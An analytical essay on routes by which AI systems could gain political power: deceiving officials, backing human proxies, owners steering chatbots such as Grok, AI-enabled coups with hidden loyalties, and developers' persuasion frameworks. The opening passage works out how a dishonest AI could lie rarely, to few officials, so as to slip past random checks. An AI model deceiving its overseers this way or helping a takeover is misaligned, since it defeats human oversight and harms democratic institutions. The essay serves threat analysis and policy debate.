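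Suppose that officials check one in twenty of an AI system's claims, at random, and that a check always exposes a lie. A single lie told to one official then has a 95 percent chance of going unnoticed. If the system tells twenty lies, the chance that all of them go unnoticed is 36 percent, and if it tells the same lie to 100 officials, the chance is less than 1 percent. A dishonest system would therefore be safest lying rarely, and to a few people who matter. But if all 100 officials use the same AI to check the claim, their checks are not independent, which is a strong reason for the proposal to have AI systems with conflicting goals check one another.

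A critic in the comments compares AI systems to human technical advisers, who often exaggerate threats in their own field or have political biases. The critic says politicians sometimes trust these advisers too much, but that this "has not been deadly to democracies". The author replies that an AI system would be both adviser and assistant, would decide what an official reads, and could influence many officials at once. The critic accepts that officials would be tempted to defer to such a capable system, but thinks this has little to do with persuasion.

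The critic's distinction suggests a better test than another persuasion experiment. A government could have a trusted team plant errors in AI advice and count how many its officials catch. If the officials caught fewer as the AI's record improved, the author's fear would look much more realistic.

The forged documents that may have influenced James Comey in 2016 are the closest parallel in the record of foreign interference, but one disputed case can't show how often this kind of deception works.

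### Helping someone who already wants power

An AI system might not need to deceive officials if it could help an ambitious person take power on its behalf. Supporters of this idea point to Lenin, Bonaparte and Hitler, and argue that if these men could take over countries, an AI system with slightly better political skills could help a human proxy do the same. It could also back several proxies at once and concentrate on those who made progress.

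The opposing view is that power resembles an efficient market, where traders have already taken any easy profits and a new opportunity disappears once others notice it. Ambitious people have likewise already tried the easy ways to gain power, and a new method provokes resistance. People notice strange events and adapt, whereas a computer detects a break-in only if it has been designed to.

Those who believe in the proxy strategy reply that societies sometimes become unstable. Lenin failed for years until the First World War gave him an opportunity, and an AI system could wait for one too. Mass unemployment caused by AI might even create such an opportunity. They also argue that dictators are far more likely than other people to have deliberately sought absolute power, so their success can't have been pure luck.

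This last argument starts from people who won and leaves out those who had similar ambitions and failed. Suppose that nine in ten dictators had such ambitions, compared with one in a thousand people overall. An ambitious person would then be 900 times as likely as the average person to become a dictator. But if the average person's chance is one in ten million, the ambitious person's chance is still only about one in 11,000.

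Backing many people would improve the odds. With the same invented numbers, if an AI system helped 1,000 ambitious people and made each ten times as likely to succeed, the chance of at least one success would be about 59 percent. But if each had even a 1 percent chance of exposing the system, at least one almost certainly would. The efficient-market view is most convincing here, because exposure would give everyone else a reason to resist.

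O'Rourke's count of covert American attempts to change foreign governments is a fairer sample than a list of famous dictators because it includes failures. The 39 percent success rate shows that political competition doesn't close off every opportunity to gain power, but these attempts had the backing of a state that could offer money, weapons and diplomatic recognition.

Lenin also had a foreign sponsor. In April 1917, Germany let him cross its territory to return to Russia, hoping that he would weaken the Russian war effort. His Bolsheviks seized the capital that autumn, then lost the election for a constituent assembly with only about a quarter of the vote. They dissolved the assembly in January 1918 and made peace with Germany two months later.

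A chatbot might also attract followers of its own by acting as a companion. Some people have become so attached to chatbots, or so deluded after talking to them, that they have damaged their own lives. But these users are not a random sample, and nobody chose them for their political usefulness. There is much less evidence that a chatbot could produce the same devotion in a particular minister or general.

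### Owners who steer a chatbot

The owner of a popular chatbot can influence its users without finding a proxy or waiting for the AI to develop goals of its own. The best-known example is Grok. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone changed the standing instructions for the version of Grok that answers questions on X, according to a company statement in 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025). Grok then began bringing up the claim that South Africa's white farmers are victims of genocide, whatever people had asked.

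Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reports that the behaviour stopped within a few hours and that many of the replies were deleted. xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day, then blamed an "unauthorized modification" that had broken its rules. Grok told users that its creators had instructed it to accept the claim, according to Nolan and Smith (2025), in *Elon Musk's AI says it was 'instructed by my creators at xAI'*, but a chatbot's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence. Jennifer Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, told Newsday that someone seemed to have hard-coded the answer and mistakenly made it appear far too often.

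If she was right, users noticed so quickly because of the mistake. Someone who had asked Grok about South African politics might have seen nothing odd in the same answer.

Less obvious changes to Grok took longer to document. When a user asked it that summer to name the greatest threat to Western civilisation, it answered "misinformation and disinformation". Musk promised to "fix that by morning", and Grok's answer changed to low fertility rates, one of his own concerns, according to Here & Now's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025).

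The New York Times later tested the effect of such changes by putting 41 political questions to Grok under the different instructions that xAI had used over time (The Decoder, *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*). Musk could change Grok's politics but couldn't control them precisely. By 11 July, answers to more than half of the questions had moved to the right, but about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues (FlowingData, *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences*, 2025).

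The newspaper published its findings in early September, about seven weeks after the July changes. It could run the test because it had the old instructions, which xAI had begun publishing after the South Africa episode. It would be harder to audit a company that kept its instructions secret or changed its model through training, or a government that controlled both the chatbot and the press.

Later models may also be easier to steer. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reports that the new model followed standing instructions better and, as a side effect, cooperated more often with harmful requests when those instructions encouraged it, at a rate of 32 percent compared with 16 percent for Grok 4. The test measured general misuse, not political bias, but the same obedience would help an owner who wanted to slant a chatbot's politics.

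Nobody has measured whether any of these changes affected a vote. The earlier estimate of about a quarter of a point for a widely used chatbot is still a reasonable starting point for a two-candidate election. It doesn't cover an owner who wants to change which issues people think about or to influence a few powerful users.

### Taking power without winning opinion

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could help a small group seize a country even if almost nobody supported it. Today, anyone who wants to seize power needs many people to cooperate, or at least not to resist. Soldiers can refuse orders, and officials can delay, resign or warn the public. In Chile, for example, General Schneider opposed the 1970 coup plot.

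AI systems that could do the work of soldiers and officials would weaken this protection. Davidson and colleagues describe three ways this might happen. A head of state or a company's chief executive could replace staff with AI systems that obey only that leader. Someone could secretly train AI systems to serve them, and those systems could pass the hidden loyalty on to their successors. Or a few people could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to plan a takeover, develop weapons or break into military networks.

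Davidson and colleagues' argument depends much less on persuasion than on whom AI systems obey and how much force those systems control. Putting Grok on the Pentagon's network does not give it command of troops, so the danger of a coup would grow mainly if armed forces gave AI systems more control before anyone could reliably test for hidden loyalties. Davidson and colleagues recommend independent audits for such loyalties, AI systems that refuse to help with coups, and access to the most capable systems for more than one group. These measures seem worthwhile even if a coup is unlikely, because it might be too late to introduce them once one had begun.

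The history of coups is a better guide here than the history of elections, but it has a similar weakness. Past plotters needed human help, and if AI removed that need, their rate of success would no longer be a reliable estimate of how future plotters would do.

### Persuasion in developers' safety frameworks

AI developers publish safety frameworks that explain which dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if a model has them. OpenAI's first framework, published in 2023, included persuasion. The highest danger level in that category was for a model that could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests.

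In April 2025, OpenAI removed the persuasion category. According to *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company would track a risk only if it was plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or irreversible. It would address persuasion through rules for how its models behave, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Those investigations later exposed the Russian and Iranian operations of October 2026.

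The AI policy researcher Shyam Krishna told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a matter for society and regulators. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected more strongly in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. He wrote that the framework's earlier coverage of persuasion was one of its strengths, and that other companies' frameworks did not cover it.

Google DeepMind took the opposite approach five months later, when *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced a danger threshold for models that could systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations and so cause severe harm. The company's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) still called the threshold exploratory. The company also argued against costly extra security for such models, reasoning that manipulation does harm relatively slowly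 and that society can defend itself.

In May 2026, OpenAI restored the subject in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document written to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. The framework lists "harmful manipulation", including election interference, among its main risks. But this category, unlike those for cyberattacks and weapons, has no defined danger levels, and OpenAI expects to rely more on monitoring after release than on tests beforehand.

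xAI does test for manipulation before release, but with a word game in which one AI tries to get another to say a secret word. Grok 4.20 won 8 percent of the time, and xAI concluded that its persuasive abilities did not pose significant risks. That is thin evidence about influence over people. A model could be bad at the game and still give an official misleading advice, or repeat its owner's opinions to millions of users.

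Giving persuasion a lower priority is reasonable for voters, whose opinions usually change slowly and can change back. It is less reasonable for officials, because a single bad decision about a war or a weapons system may be irreversible. These frameworks also focus mainly on outsiders who misuse a model, or models that act against their developers' wishes. Google DeepMind considers background checks and restricted access enough to prevent misuse by insiders, but these controls offer little protection if the person steering the model runs the company.

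### Where the election record still applies

Past interventions are only weak evidence about owners who steer chatbots. They are relevant because the result is still a change in votes, but a chatbot's owner already has the kind of audience that the superpowers had to reach through local parties, newspapers and radio stations.

The election record is also a weak guide to human proxies. Like the great powers, an AI system would probably need a politician who already had supporters. But vote shares can't be used to estimate the chance that someone will take power by force. Attempted revolutions and coups, including those that failed, are a better place to start.

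If AI companions influenced many users' votes, Levin's results would offer a rough comparison, but those results can't be used to predict what a devoted user might do for a chatbot.

The election record does not provide a useful estimate of how likely political influence through trusted advisers or an AI-assisted seizure of power is. Neither depends on changing the minds of a large electorate, so a small average effect on votes is not evidence that either is unlikely.
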